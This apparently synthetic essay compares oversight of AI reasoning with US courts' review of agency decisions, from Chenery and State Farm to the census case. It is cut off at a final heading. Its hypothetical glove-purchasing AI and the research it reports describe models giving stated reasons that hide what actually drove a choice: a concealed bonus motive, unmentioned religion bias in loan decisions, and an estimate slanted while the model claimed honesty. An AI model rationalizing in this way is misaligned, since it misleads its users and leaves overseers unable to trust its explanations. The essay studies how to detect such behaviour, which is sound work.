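# Reviewing an AI's Reasoning or Inspecting the AI: The Administrative-Law Model of Oversight

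## Two ways to oversee a decision-maker

An overseer can check an expert's work in two ways. Review of the reasoning means judging the reasons and evidence the expert presents, without asking what went on in the expert's head. Inspection of the reasoner means examining the decision-maker itself, whether by looking for an official's bias or hidden motive or by studying the internal computation behind an artificial intelligence (AI) system's answer. United States courts that review government agencies mostly review the reasoning and are reluctant to inspect the reasoner. People who oversee AI now face the same choice, because language models (systems such as ChatGPT and Claude that produce text) can write out reasons for what they recommend, and researchers have begun to find ways to study the models' internal computation.

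### A hospital and its gloves

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to choose between two suppliers of surgical gloves. Supplier A is slightly cheaper and delivers a day sooner, but supplier B's gloves tear less often, so a sensible buyer could defend either choice. The system recommends A in a memo that cites price and delivery. But the staff's instructions to the system include the sentence "The purchasing manager likes supplier A", and that sentence caused the recommendation. If the staff delete it, the system recommends B. If they keep it but swap the two suppliers' prices and delivery times, the system still recommends A and gives different reasons in its memo.

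An auditor could examine the outcome, the procedure, the reasoning presented or the reasoner. For the outcome, the auditor would check whether the gloves arrive and hold up. For the procedure, the auditor would check whether the system collected both quotes and verified the safety certificates. For the reasoning presented, the auditor would check whether the memo's figures are right and support A. For the reasoner, the auditor would investigate what made the system pick A. The gloves could be fine, the quotes all on file and the memo accurate, even though the manager's taste determined the choice.

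In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) found something close to this in an experiment. They asked eight models, some of them small and fairly old, to advise a fictional company on whether to cut spending, such as funding for a research programme. Each model also saw a document showing that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials, forecast income was $30,000 below that target. Two sentences in the instructions specified whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

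Putting the bonus at risk raised the recommended cut by 8.1 percentage points of the budget when the model reported to the chief executive, and by 4.3 points when it reported to the auditor. The difference between these effects is small and the evidence for it is weak (p = 0.065), though the evidence is stronger when the auditor and board trials are pooled for the comparison (p = 0.027). In one trial, the model calculated in its working text that ending the research programme would secure the bonus, then added that the bonus should not be the main driver. Its explanation to the chief executive mentioned neither point, citing the departure of the lead chemist and pressure on margins. So and Imas caution that comparing the two texts does not establish why they differ.

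### Adequate reasons and operative reasons

The auditor can ask two separate questions about the memo. The first is whether its reasons are adequate, meaning accurate and good enough to justify choosing A. The second is whether they are operative, meaning that they actually made a difference to the decision. A factor can be operative even if no one stated it. The answers to the two questions combine in four ways.

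| | Price and delivery were operative | Price and delivery were not operative |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons adequate: the figures are right and support A | Review passes the memo. Inspection confirms it. | Review passes the memo. Only inspection can find the manager's sentence. |
| Reasons inadequate: A is in fact dearer and slower | Review catches the error. Inspection finds that the system misread a quote and acted on the misreading. | Review catches the error but not its source. Inspection can find the manager's sentence. |

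The bottom-left cell shows that knowing what drove a decision is useful only if the inspector also has a standard for what should drive it. An inspector who asks only whether the stated reasons were the real ones will approve the memo, because the system did act on the wrong price.

The original example is in the top-right cell, which is the hard case. A memo in that cell can match one in the top-left cell word for word, so even a careful reviewer would find nothing wrong with it. If A was a defensible choice anyway, this may not matter much for one order of gloves. It does matter over a few hundred orders, because the manager's favourite will win every close contest and each memo will look fine on its own. The memo also misleads the hospital about what would change the advice. If B cut its price, the hospital would expect the recommendation to change, but it would not.

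Rationalization is giving reasons for a conclusion that was reached on other grounds. (Lawyers call a stated reason that was not the real one a pretext.) Rationalization doesn't require intent to deceive, since a person can rationalize sincerely. An auditor who finds that the manager's sentence influenced a decision therefore doesn't need to determine whether the AI system "meant" to hide that influence.

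Finding an operative reason usually requires changing one thing and seeing whether the decision changes, as in the test on the gloves. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) automated this kind of test for seven models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. The software proposes a factor, writes two versions of each application that differ in that factor, and collects the pairs where the decision flips. It reports a hidden bias when the flips lean significantly one way and the model cites the factor as a justification in no more than 30% of those pairs. Dismissing the factor as irrelevant also counts as citing it.

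One of their loan cases shows how the hard cell looks to a reviewer. They changed a single sentence about the applicant's religion and left the finances alone. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, rejected one version, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the ground that good credit outweighed the same ratio. A loan officer who read either explanation alone would accept it. One flipped pair could be chance, since models vary from run to run, so the evidence for bias comes from the full set of 2,500 applications. Across that set, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

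### What an overseer might see

So far the auditor has had only the memo. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four tiers of access, ordered by how close each comes to the model's computation.

- Tier I is the internal computation: the activations, which are the numbers a network calculates as it processes text, and the causal pathways through them. An auditor might look for a pattern of numbers that represents the manager's preference, and test whether altering it changes the recommendation.
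- Tier II is the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. It might contain the words "the manager likes A, so A is the safe choice".
- Tier III is a processed version of that text, such as a summary released by the model's provider. The summary might read "compared the two suppliers on cost, speed and fit".
- Tier IV is the final explanation for the user, which in the example is the memo.

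Each step down the list can lose information or add distortion. Li and colleagues note that a summary can drop the hesitations and reversals that would have put a reader on guard, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that final answers were often less candid than the reasoning before them. Models asked to pick at random between two leisure activities for a user mostly presented the pick as random, even when a summary of the reasoning indicated that the model was choosing the activity it preferred.

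Customers of the big commercial providers get Tiers III and IV at most. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer documentation page, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can request a summary written by a different model, but recent models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and supplies a summary only on request. The companies can see Tiers I and II, as can anyone running a model with public weights. A hospital and its AI provider could therefore be thinking of different texts when they disagree about whether reviewing the reasoning is enough.

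The raw chain of thought is both a text to read and a part of the machinery. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, passes information upward through a fixed stack of layers each time it produces a token (a word or part of one). It can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it down and reading it again. Any long enough series of steps must therefore pass through the text, which works as the model's memory. An overseer who reads the chain of thought is still reviewing the reasoning, because they are judging words, but this comes closer to inspecting the AI than reading the memo does. Choosing between two glove suppliers may not need a long series of steps, though, in which case the deciding factor need not appear in the text.

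### Faithfulness and monitorability

Two terms describe how useful written reasoning is to an overseer. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a given monitor can detect a given property of the model's behaviour from the material it has. A monitor is a person or second model that reads a model's reasoning or actions and judges them. Unlike faithfulness, monitorability depends partly on who the monitor is and what it is looking for.

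Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because a model's internal computation can't yet be fully interpreted as a process of reasoning. Monitorability is easier to test. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes one method, which is to alter the model's input, check that its behaviour responds, and see whether a monitor can infer the corresponding change from the reasoning. For the hospital, that would mean running the system with and without the manager's sentence and asking the auditor to tell from the text when the sentence affected the system's behaviour.

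Either property can hold without the other. Suppose line 212 of a 600-line chain of thought reads "PM pref = A, go A", and the AI did choose A for that reason. The text is faithful, but an auditor who does not know that PM stands for the purchasing manager, or who stops reading at line 100, will miss the reason.

Li and colleagues report a similar real case, though the evidence that the model's reasoning was faithful is thin. They had a model analyse computer code for security flaws, and found a direction in its activations associated with identifying a vulnerability. Removing that direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which suggests that the stated step had some causal role. They then gave a jury of three other models the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. The jury graded the analyses correctly 42% of the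 time, less than the 53% it would have scored by always giving the most common grade.

For the reverse case, suppose the chain of thought contains a promise to ignore the manager's preference, followed by three recalculations of delivery time, each more favourable to A. As an account of the decision the promise is false, so the text is unfaithful. The auditor will be suspicious all the same. Betley and colleagues caught Claude Opus 4.6 doing much this when they asked it how many black spots there are on all the world's living giraffes. The user had promised a donation to a good cause if the estimate did not exceed 40 million, and to a bad one if it did. In the summarized reasoning the estimate slid from 54 million to 48, then 41, then 36, amid repeated assurances that the number was honest. A reader who believed the assurances would come away misled, while one who watched the numbers would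 not. (The slide alone is only suggestive. The firmer evidence of bias comes from comparing the model's answers with those it gave when the good cause lay on the other side of the threshold.)

A chain of thought can also be readable without showing the auditor which reason determined the decision. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a model's mathematical reasoning mattered by restarting the model from that point, typically 50 times, and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one solution, two steps in which the model doubted its own set-up looked equally important, but one left the chance of reaching that answer unchanged while the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Other models asked to pick out the steps that mattered did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best performance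 the measurements would allow. The hospital's auditor would have the same difficulty telling which reason mattered in a chain of thought that mentions price, delivery and the manager in three consecutive lines.

### The court and the agency

The question arises because the overseer usually knows less than the expert. If the auditor could work out the best glove supplier alone, they could check the answer directly and would hardly need the memo. Generalist judges have long been in this position with specialist agencies. During deliberations over a technical case on air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens said, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) traces the American version of this problem to 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railroads that legislatures and courts could not manage alone.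 Judges could not redo the commission's economics, so the law came to rely on written records and stated reasons, which a non-expert can check.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compares AI systems to government agencies. Agencies know more than the courts that review them, and they sometimes drift from the purposes Congress gave them. An advanced AI system may likewise know more than its overseers and drift from the purposes they gave it. One important difference is that a judge cannot look inside an official's mind, whereas researchers can record every number in a neural network, even if they can so far interpret only some of them. Inspection is therefore at least possible for AI, but people who accept the comparison with courts still disagree about what role inspection should play.

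On one view, overseers should require an AI system to give its reasons and supporting evidence, and should accept or reject its decisions on that basis. They should inspect its internal computation only if something in the record gives them reason to.

On the other view, overseers should examine the system's internal computation, as far as current methods allow, to find out what produced a decision. They should treat the reasons the system gives as another output to check against what they find.

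## How courts judge an agency's reasoning

Federal courts in the United States review most agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. A court must set aside a decision that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Drawing partly on cases older than the Act, the Supreme Court has interpreted this standard to require agencies to explain their decisions, though the wording does not mention reasons. Arbitrary-and-capricious review now consists largely of testing those explanations.

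Judges apply this test to the administrative record, meaning the documents and evidence the agency had when it decided, and not to material that either side gathers afterwards. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the federal bank regulator had turned down an application to open a new bank and explained why in a short letter. An appeals court wanted a trial at which a judge would hear the evidence afresh. The Supreme Court held that the trial court had to judge the decision on the existing file, though it could ask the regulator for a fuller explanation if the letter was too thin to review. An auditor who followed this rule at the hospital would read the two glove quotes, the safety certificates and the memo, and would not order new tests of the gloves.

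### The two rounds of Chenery

Courts also judge an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave at the time, even if better ones were available. Lawyers call this the *Chenery* rule, after a dispute over share purchases. In 1937 the managers of Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to approve a plan to reorganize the company. While the SEC considered a series of plans, the managers bought 12,407 of the company's 159,269 preferred shares on the open market. The fourth plan would have converted those shares into more than 10% of the new company's common stock.

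The SEC found no fraud or concealment. It still refused to let the managers convert their shares as other holders could, and made them surrender the shares at cost plus 4% interest. It justified this by saying that courts had long forbidden people in positions of trust to trade in the property they manage.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), Justice Felix Frankfurter found that those precedents did not go so far, since no court had barred managers from buying their company's shares merely because they were managers. The SEC then offered the Court a better argument, that managers control the timing of a reorganization and that its own long experience with such cases justified a strict rule. Frankfurter agreed that the SEC had the power to act on such a ground, but the Court sent the order back because the SEC had not based it on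 that ground.

Frankfurter's explanation was based on who was entitled to make the judgment. An appeals court will normally uphold a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, since sending the case back would waste time. It will not do so when the result depends on a fact that only a jury can find and no jury has found. Frankfurter treated the SEC's policy judgments the same way. Congress had assigned those judgments to the SEC, so a court that supplied a missing one would be taking over the SEC's job, even if it did so to help the SEC win.

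Justice Hugo Black, dissenting with two others, thought it pointless to make the SEC explain its decision again. He found its purpose already clear and predicted that it would simply rewrite its opinion with more words.

The SEC reconsidered the case and refused the managers again, this time basing its decision on the statute and its own experience. It reasoned that managers in a reorganization set dividends and accounting policy, draft the plan and can amend it at any time, so they have many ways to keep the share price low while they are buying. When the case came back in 1947, the Supreme Court upheld the order. Justice Frank Murphy wrote that the wisdom of the SEC's principle was not the Court's concern. Justice Robert Jackson protested that neither the order nor the evidence had changed, and that judicial review had become "a mere feint". He complained that the majority was deferring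 to the SEC's accumulated experience with a problem the agency had never faced before.

*Chenery* holds an agency to its stated reasons without establishing that they were its operative reasons. Under the 1943 opinion, a court must judge an order on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based". This sounds like a test of operative reasons, but Frankfurter identified the grounds by reading the SEC's published opinion. He did not ask whether the commissioners had disliked insider profits from the start and looked for precedents afterwards. In 1947, nobody asked whether the new grounds had motivated the commissioners or had only been written to survive review.

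The SEC faced a similar problem with company managers, whose motives it couldn't see. It chose not to investigate those motives, reasoning that probing the officials' "mental processes and personal integrity" would be slow and difficult, and that a conflict of interest could sway them without their noticing. Instead, it took away the profit whether or not anyone had acted in bad faith.

### State Farm and the four defects

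Justice Byron White (1983) gave the list lawyers still use to attack an agency's reasoning in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*. The case concerned passive restraints, which protect people in a car without their doing anything. In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year. In 1981, under a new president, the department's safety agency cancelled the requirement.

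The agency had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, and most of those belts would detach easily. The agency reasoned that if drivers detached the belts and left them that way, the rule would cost about $1 billion and might save few lives.

White named four defects that would normally make a decision arbitrary:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
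- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation runs counter to the evidence before it.
- Its explanation is so implausible that neither a difference of view nor expertise could account for it.

The agency's clearest failure was of the second kind. If detachable belts were the problem, it could have required airbags, which it still regarded as effective, but it had not written one sentence about that option. Its critics only had to show that the agency had not considered an airbag rule, not that such a rule was the right answer. In court, the car industry gave reasons for rejecting the rule, including the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars and the risk of public hostility. White, following *Chenery*, would not consider these reasons because they came from lawyers and not from the agency.

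White found a subtler omission in the agency's treatment of detachable automatic belts. Surveys of drivers whose cars already had automatic belts showed more than double the usual rate of belt use. The agency doubted that this would carry over to the general public, partly because those drivers had chosen the belts and their cars would not start with the belts undone. White accepted that doubt as a matter for experts. But an automatic belt, unlike a manual one, keeps working until someone unhooks it. The agency's own studies had found that inertia was an important reason people didn't wear belts, yet it had not considered whether inertia would also keep people from unhooking automatic ones.

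The agency's treatment of belts that could not be detached came closest to the third defect. The agency had grouped them with the ignition interlock, a hated device that stopped a car from starting until the belts were fastened, and predicted the same public anger. These belts did not interfere with driving, and White quoted the lower court's finding that "every indication in the record points the other way". In 1978 the agency had also accepted that passengers could get out of them in an emergency. White wrote that the agency was free to change its mind but had to explain why. The Court found neither of the other two defects. Cost was a proper consideration, though Congress had put safety first, and nobody on the Court treated the agency's position as absurd.

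All nine justices agreed about airbags and non-detachable belts, but they split five to four on detachable belts. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four, thought the agency's explanation adequate, "while by no means a model". He added that the change of policy seemed to result from the election of a president from a different party, which he considered a perfectly respectable reason for an agency to reconsider costs and benefits. If he was right about the cause, the agency cancelled the rule partly for a political reason that its explanation did not mention. Justice White's majority opinion did not look for a political reason or say that one would be improper.

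The remand turned out differently from the one in *Chenery*. As a later Justice Department brief recounts, the Secretary of Transportation adopted a new standard requiring passive restraints in all new cars, with a four-year phase-in from September 1986. (How often review changes what agencies do, and not only how they explain it, is a separate question that two cases can't settle.)

### How much explanation to demand

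Courts call the close scrutiny applied in *State Farm* hard look review. Gersen and Vermeule (2016), in *Thin Rationality Review*, argued that judges should ask for much less. Agencies work with limited time, money and information. If the evidence doesn't favor either of two options and more research isn't worth the time and money, a rational agency should pick one. It then has a good reason for deciding without further study but none for preferring that option to the other, so a court that insists on such a reason gives the agency a strong incentive to make one up.

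Gersen and Vermeule also disputed that *State Farm* represents the law as the Supreme Court applies it. They gave more weight to *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC*, decided earlier the same month. In that case, the Court upheld a nuclear regulator's assumption that buried waste would release no radiation, and told judges to defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontier of science.

White had partly anticipated the point about uncertainty. He wrote that an agency may act on serious doubts, but it can't just recite the words "substantial uncertainty". It has to connect its evidence to its choice, and would generally have to explain why it acted before looking for more. Gersen and Vermeule would demand less of an agency at that last step. Their argument is strongest where the choice is close, as with the gloves. It is weaker as a defense of the agency's silence about airbags, since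 the agency already had years of research on them and could have considered the option with little effort.

English common law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons for their decisions. The House of Lords, then the highest court, acknowledged this in *Doody* (1993) but still required reasons in that case. The Home Secretary was deciding how long people serving life sentences must stay in prison, and fairness demanded that they know why he had departed from the judges' advice. Parliament has imposed the duty by statute in many fields, and courts have added it in others. In *Dover District Council v. CPRE Kent* (2017), for example, the UK Supreme Court ruled against councillors who had approved a large housing scheme in a protected landscape without adequately explaining why they had departed from their planning officers' advice. Where no duty applies, an English court can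 still ask whether a decision was lawful, fairly made and within the range of reasonable choices. Judicial review can therefore work without requiring reasons for every decision, but without them a reviewer has less to check when the subject is too technical to judge by results.

### Questioning the Secretary

The rule against examining officials' minds came from a dispute over the fees for selling livestock. In June 1933 Secretary of Agriculture Henry Wallace set maximum rates for the firms that sold animals on commission at the Kansas City stockyards. The statute required a "full hearing" first. The firms brought fifty lawsuits, alleging that Wallace had signed the order without reading the evidence or hearing the arguments, and that he knew only what his staff had told him.

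Government lawyers answered with the presumption of regularity, the courts' starting assumption that officials did their duty properly and gave their real reasons. They warned that administration might stall if people could make officials testify about how carefully they had thought. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the presumption did not settle the matter. Wallace's order said he had given the whole record "careful consideration", but Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that this statement was not conclusive, because an official could otherwise satisfy any procedural requirement by asserting that he had met it. The firms were entitled to try to prove that no proper hearing had taken place.

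Wallace therefore had to answer written questions about how he had reached his decision, and he and several assistants testified. When the case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court, its opinion in *Morgan v. United States* (1938) recorded that he had dipped into the enormous record to get its drift, read the firms' briefs at home, and discussed the case with his officials. The Court declined to decide whether that was enough consideration. It struck down the order because the firms had never had a fair chance to answer the government's case. Officials who had acted as the firms' opponents had prepared the findings, and the firms did not see them until Wallace had signed.

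Wallace then had to decide what the rates should have been, so that a court could distribute money it had held during the dispute. The firms challenged that decision too, and the trial judge let them question Wallace again. They asked how he had studied the record and why he had disregarded a subordinate's memorandum that favoured them. In the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination". Nobody may cross-examine a judge about how he reached a verdict, and Frankfurter thought an official doing similar work deserved the same respect.

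Together, the *Morgan* cases let a court check whether certain steps happened, such as the decision-maker receiving the evidence and the other side having a chance to reply. The court may not ask how the decision-maker weighed that evidence. This distinction is less clear than it seems, because the evidence about the hearing in 1938 included testimony from Wallace and his aides.

The presumption of regularity makes the rule against questioning officials harder to get around. In *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926), the Supreme Court held that judges presume officials did their duty unless there is clear evidence to the contrary. Much of the evidence about an official's real reasons is in that official's head or in internal papers, so a challenger who may not question the official will rarely have enough to overcome the presumption, even if the stated reasons are false.

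### Reasons that arrive late

In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), local residents challenged Secretary of Transportation John Volpe's approval of a motorway through Overton Park in Memphis. Congress had barred federal money for a road through a public park if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative, but Volpe gave no reasons for rejecting the alternatives. His department responded to the lawsuit with affidavits written for it. The Supreme Court dismissed these as after-the-fact rationalizations and sent the case back for review on the record that had been before Volpe.

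The court added that the trial judge might need to hear from the officials themselves, because without written findings there might be no other way to learn why they had acted. Where an agency had made findings at the time, a challenger would need a strong showing of bad faith before questioning its officials. An agency that explains its decisions when it makes them therefore largely protects its officials from cross-examination.

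The Court faced a harder case in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), because the reasons given after the decision came from the head of the agency rather than its lawyers. In 2017 the acting Secretary, Elaine Duke, ended a programme for people brought to the country illegally as children, which shielded them from deportation and gave them access to work permits. She relied on the Attorney General's view that the programme was unlawful. After a judge found her explanation inadequate, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, issued a second memorandum in 2018 that defended the decision and added policy reasons.

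Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a majority of five, wrote that an agency in this position can either explain more fully the reasons it had when it acted, or make a new decision, with new reasons, and follow whatever procedure that requires. Nielsen had chosen to stand by Duke's decision, so she could not add to Duke's reasons. The Court judged the decision on those reasons alone and found it inadequate. Even if the work permits were unlawful, Duke had not considered keeping the protection from deportation without them, and she had ignored how far people had come to rely on the programme.

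Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that the ban on late reasons was meant for lawyers' arguments in court, and that Nielsen was the official in charge. He expected that the department could relabel her memorandum and reissue it, which is close to what Black had said in 1943. Roberts answered that requiring reasons at the time of the decision keeps the agency from forcing its critics to chase a moving target, and gives some confidence that its reasons are not just convenient positions for a lawsuit. The rule gives only limited assurance of sincerity, because an agency can still invent a reason when it makes the decision, although it can't yet know exactly which objections it will need to meet.

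### Questions of law after Loper Bright

The *Chenery* rule covers judgments that belong to the agency. For forty years these included many judgments about what statutes mean, because under *Chevron* (1984) courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that a statute has a single best meaning, which judges must find for themselves. That left lower courts to decide whether an agency should still lose if it read the statute correctly but defended its reading badly.

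*Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2026), a commentary by a lawyer at the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, collects several rulings on the point. The case in its title concerned a 2020 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on when a polluting plant needs a permit before it can be modified. Environmental groups argued that the EPA had adopted the rule as a policy choice of the kind *Chevron* allowed, so a court could not now uphold it as the best reading of the Clean Air Act. Judge Karen Henderson, writing for a unanimous panel of the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, said it was "far from certain" that *Chenery* applied. She saw reason to think that it does not govern a pure question of statutory interpretation after *Loper Bright*. She did not have to decide, because the panel concluded that the EPA had offered the best-reading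 argument when it made the rule.

Another federal judge had gone further in a consumer-finance case, ruling that *Chenery* does not limit which arguments about a statute's meaning a court may consider. A third, Randolph Moss, was more careful, noting that only the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions. But he said a judge should still ask whether anything remains for an agency to do once the court has settled what the law means.

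A mine-safety dispute shows the practical difference. Under *Chevron*, the D.C. Circuit had sent back the Labor Department's view that a trucking company's facility counted as a "mine" for a better explanation. After *Loper Bright*, the same court decided the question itself and held that the facility was a mine. According to Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, a company can no longer expect a second chance merely because the agency explained its legal view poorly.

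The exemption fits what Frankfurter wrote in 1943, when he tied the rule to judgments "which the agency alone is authorized to make". If a judge can and must work out the answer independently, the agency's reasoning is just one more argument. But it can be hard to decide which questions are purely legal. Bolinder (2026) warns that some courts have failed to separate their review of legal questions from their review of agency choices, and so have gone back to deferring to agencies on questions of law. He wants courts to be stricter with agencies about what a statute means and more lenient about the choices it leaves to them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Cert. Petition Chamber v. EPA*, a request for Supreme Court review in a case about fine-particle pollution, argues that the D.C. Circuit broke the *Chenery* rule by relying on its own theory of the EPA's authority.

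A related dispute is whether an agency must explain a change in its reading of a statute. In *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, the D.C. Circuit suggested that a court doesn't need such an explanation once it has determined what the statute means. Notice & Comment's *The Change-in-Position Doctrine After Centro de Trabajadores (D.C. Cir.)* argues that the duty to explain changes of position survives the ruling.

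### Why judges leave minds alone

Judges and scholars have defended this body of law on several grounds, few of which require an agency's stated reasons to be its real ones.

One reason courts judge an agency's reasoning is that judges lack the expertise and the authority to make the agency's choice themselves. That is why White left the safety agency to interpret the seat-belt surveys and why Frankfurter would not write the SEC's policy for it. For this purpose, the agency need only commit itself to a rationale a court can check. The rationale need not be sincere, because a judge can find that an explanation ignores airbags without knowing whether anyone believed it.

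Respect for another branch of government is closer to an assumption of honesty. Frankfurter compared the Secretary to a judge, treating both as people whose word deserves trust, and the presumption of regularity turns that trust into a rule about the burden of proof. Courts adopted the rule without measuring how often officials' stated reasons are their real ones, so it is not evidence that they usually are.

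The need to protect candid deliberation, if anything, supports the opposite conclusion. Subordinates may stop writing frank memoranda, like the one Wallace disregarded, if they expect them to be read out in court. This worry makes sense only if officials say things in private that they would not put in the published explanation. Some of these will be rejected arguments and passing doubts, but others may be the considerations that decided the matter.

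The last defence is political accountability. Congress doesn't have to explain its laws, and courts will uphold them on grounds it never mentioned, but they won't do this for an agency's decisions. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) argues that this difference rests on more than distrust of agency lawyers. On Stack's account, an agency that receives power from Congress also takes on a duty to state its grounds for using that power, so that officials who answer to the public have to take responsibility for those grounds. An insincere reason still provides some accountability. If an agency says it is cancelling a rule because the seat belts can be detached, its opponents can rebut that reason, and the agency will struggle to ignore the same fact in its next decision. But if the real reason lies elsewhere, voters who argue over the belts are holding the agency to account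 for the wrong thing. A false reason weakens this defence more than the others, and the Supreme Court invoked accountability when it refused to accept the government's stated reason in the 2019 census case.

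## When courts look behind the stated reasons

The rule against examining officials' minds has an exception, set out in *Overton Park*, for "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". The Supreme Court did not define those words, and Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2019 that the Court had never before found the exception satisfied.

### The citizenship question

Thomas was dissenting in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a Supreme Court case about a citizenship question on the census. The census determines how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives, and it guides the distribution of federal money. In March 2018 Secretary of Commerce Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship, which no census had done since 1950. The only reason he gave was that the Department of Justice wanted citizenship figures for each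 census block, the small unit from which officials build voting districts, to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act's ban on diluting minority votes. Eighteen states sued, along with cities and groups that work with immigrants. They feared that noncitizens would not return the form, and that their states would lose seats and money.

The Supreme Court found Ross's choice reasonable when it took his stated reasons at face value. The Census Bureau had advised him to use existing government records instead, but those records were missing for about 10% of the population. If it used records alone, the Bureau would have had to estimate the citizenship of 35 million people, compared with 13.8 million if the census also asked about citizenship. It was confident it could build a good model for the 35 million but had not yet built one. It also predicted that the question would cut responses from noncitizen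 households by 5.1%, though it could not rule out other explanations for the pattern behind that figure. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five justices, held that Ross could reasonably weigh these uncertainties as he had. Justice Stephen Breyer and three others disagreed. Breyer pointed to the Bureau's estimate that 630,000 more households would fail to respond, and thought the evidence showed that the question would make the citizenship data worse.

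Ordinary review of the reasoning would have stopped there, but the case went further because of a document the government filed. In June 2018 the Commerce Department gave the trial court its administrative record. Shortly afterwards, at the Justice Department's urging, Ross added a background memo in which he disclosed that he had been considering the question since early 2017 and had asked the Justice Department whether it would make the request. The challengers argued that the record must therefore be incomplete. The judge agreed, and the parties added more than 12,000 pages of emails and internal papers.

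At the same hearing, the judge let the challengers gather evidence outside the record and question certain officials under oath. The Supreme Court blocked the questioning of Ross. It later held that the judge had allowed the outside evidence too early but that the 12,000 pages largely justified it after the fact.

Those pages showed that Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, and they gave no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His director of policy did not know why Ross wanted the question, but thought it was his job to "find the best rationale". The director approached the Department of Homeland Security and the office that runs the immigration courts, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act, without success. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers showed interest only after Ross personally contacted the Attorney General. Commerce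 staff and advisers then supplied much of the letter requesting the question. After the Justice Department sent the letter, its officials declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

Roberts wrote that the only reason Ross gave "seems to have been contrived". He inferred this in large part from timing, since a reason that Ross adopted late in the process could hardly have started it. Roberts found nothing improper in any single step. An official may arrive with a preferred policy, look for allies and ask lawyers to build a case for it, and a court may not reject a stated reason merely because the official also had unstated ones or because politics played a part. But agencies must explain themselves so that courts and the public can examine their genuine reasons, Roberts wrote, and judges need not show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". He never said what the real reason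 was. The trial judge had called it unknown and found too little evidence to prove that Ross meant to discriminate.

The case belongs in the same cell of the table as the glove memo, where the stated reason is adequate but not operative. Roberts was the only justice who found the reason both adequate and pretextual. The four who joined him on pretext thought the reason inadequate, and the four who joined him on adequacy would have let the decision stand.

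Thomas, joined by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh, complained that the Court had for the first time struck down an agency's decision "solely because it questions the sincerity of the agency's otherwise adequate rationale". The Administrative Procedure Act does not list pretext as a defect. He thought a hidden motive could matter, at most, if the stated reason had played no part in the decision, because the decision would then have nothing to support it. In his view, the evidence showed only that Ross had several reasons. A senior Justice Department official had drafted the request, and five other lawyers there had reviewed it. Ross had also changed his plan after hearing from the Bureau, adding government records to the question he first favoured. Thomas took this as a sign that Ross was really deliberating.

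Whether Ross's motive matters depends on the purpose of an explanation. If an explanation only has to show that a choice was within reasonable bounds, Ross's did that, and his motive is irrelevant. Roberts's answer depends on the further premise that the public should be able to argue with the government about its actual reasons. Anyone who spent 2018 showing that the Justice Department could enforce the Voting Rights Act without better data was arguing about a reason that had not driven the decision. Thomas has the stronger argument about proof, though. Roberts relied on "several points, taken together" without saying how large a mismatch must be before a court may call a reason contrived, and Thomas expected opponents of every major policy to bring similar challenges. His example was the Obama-era order on internet regulation, where Republican Senate staff had collected similar evidence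 of White House pressure.

The Court sent the decision back without holding that a citizenship question was unlawful. The government had said it needed to finalize the forms by the end of June, and the Court ruled on June 27. In July the administration gave up on the question. The remand changed the outcome, but the deadline makes it hard to know whether a department with more time would simply have written a better explanation.

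### Bias, closed minds and forbidden purposes

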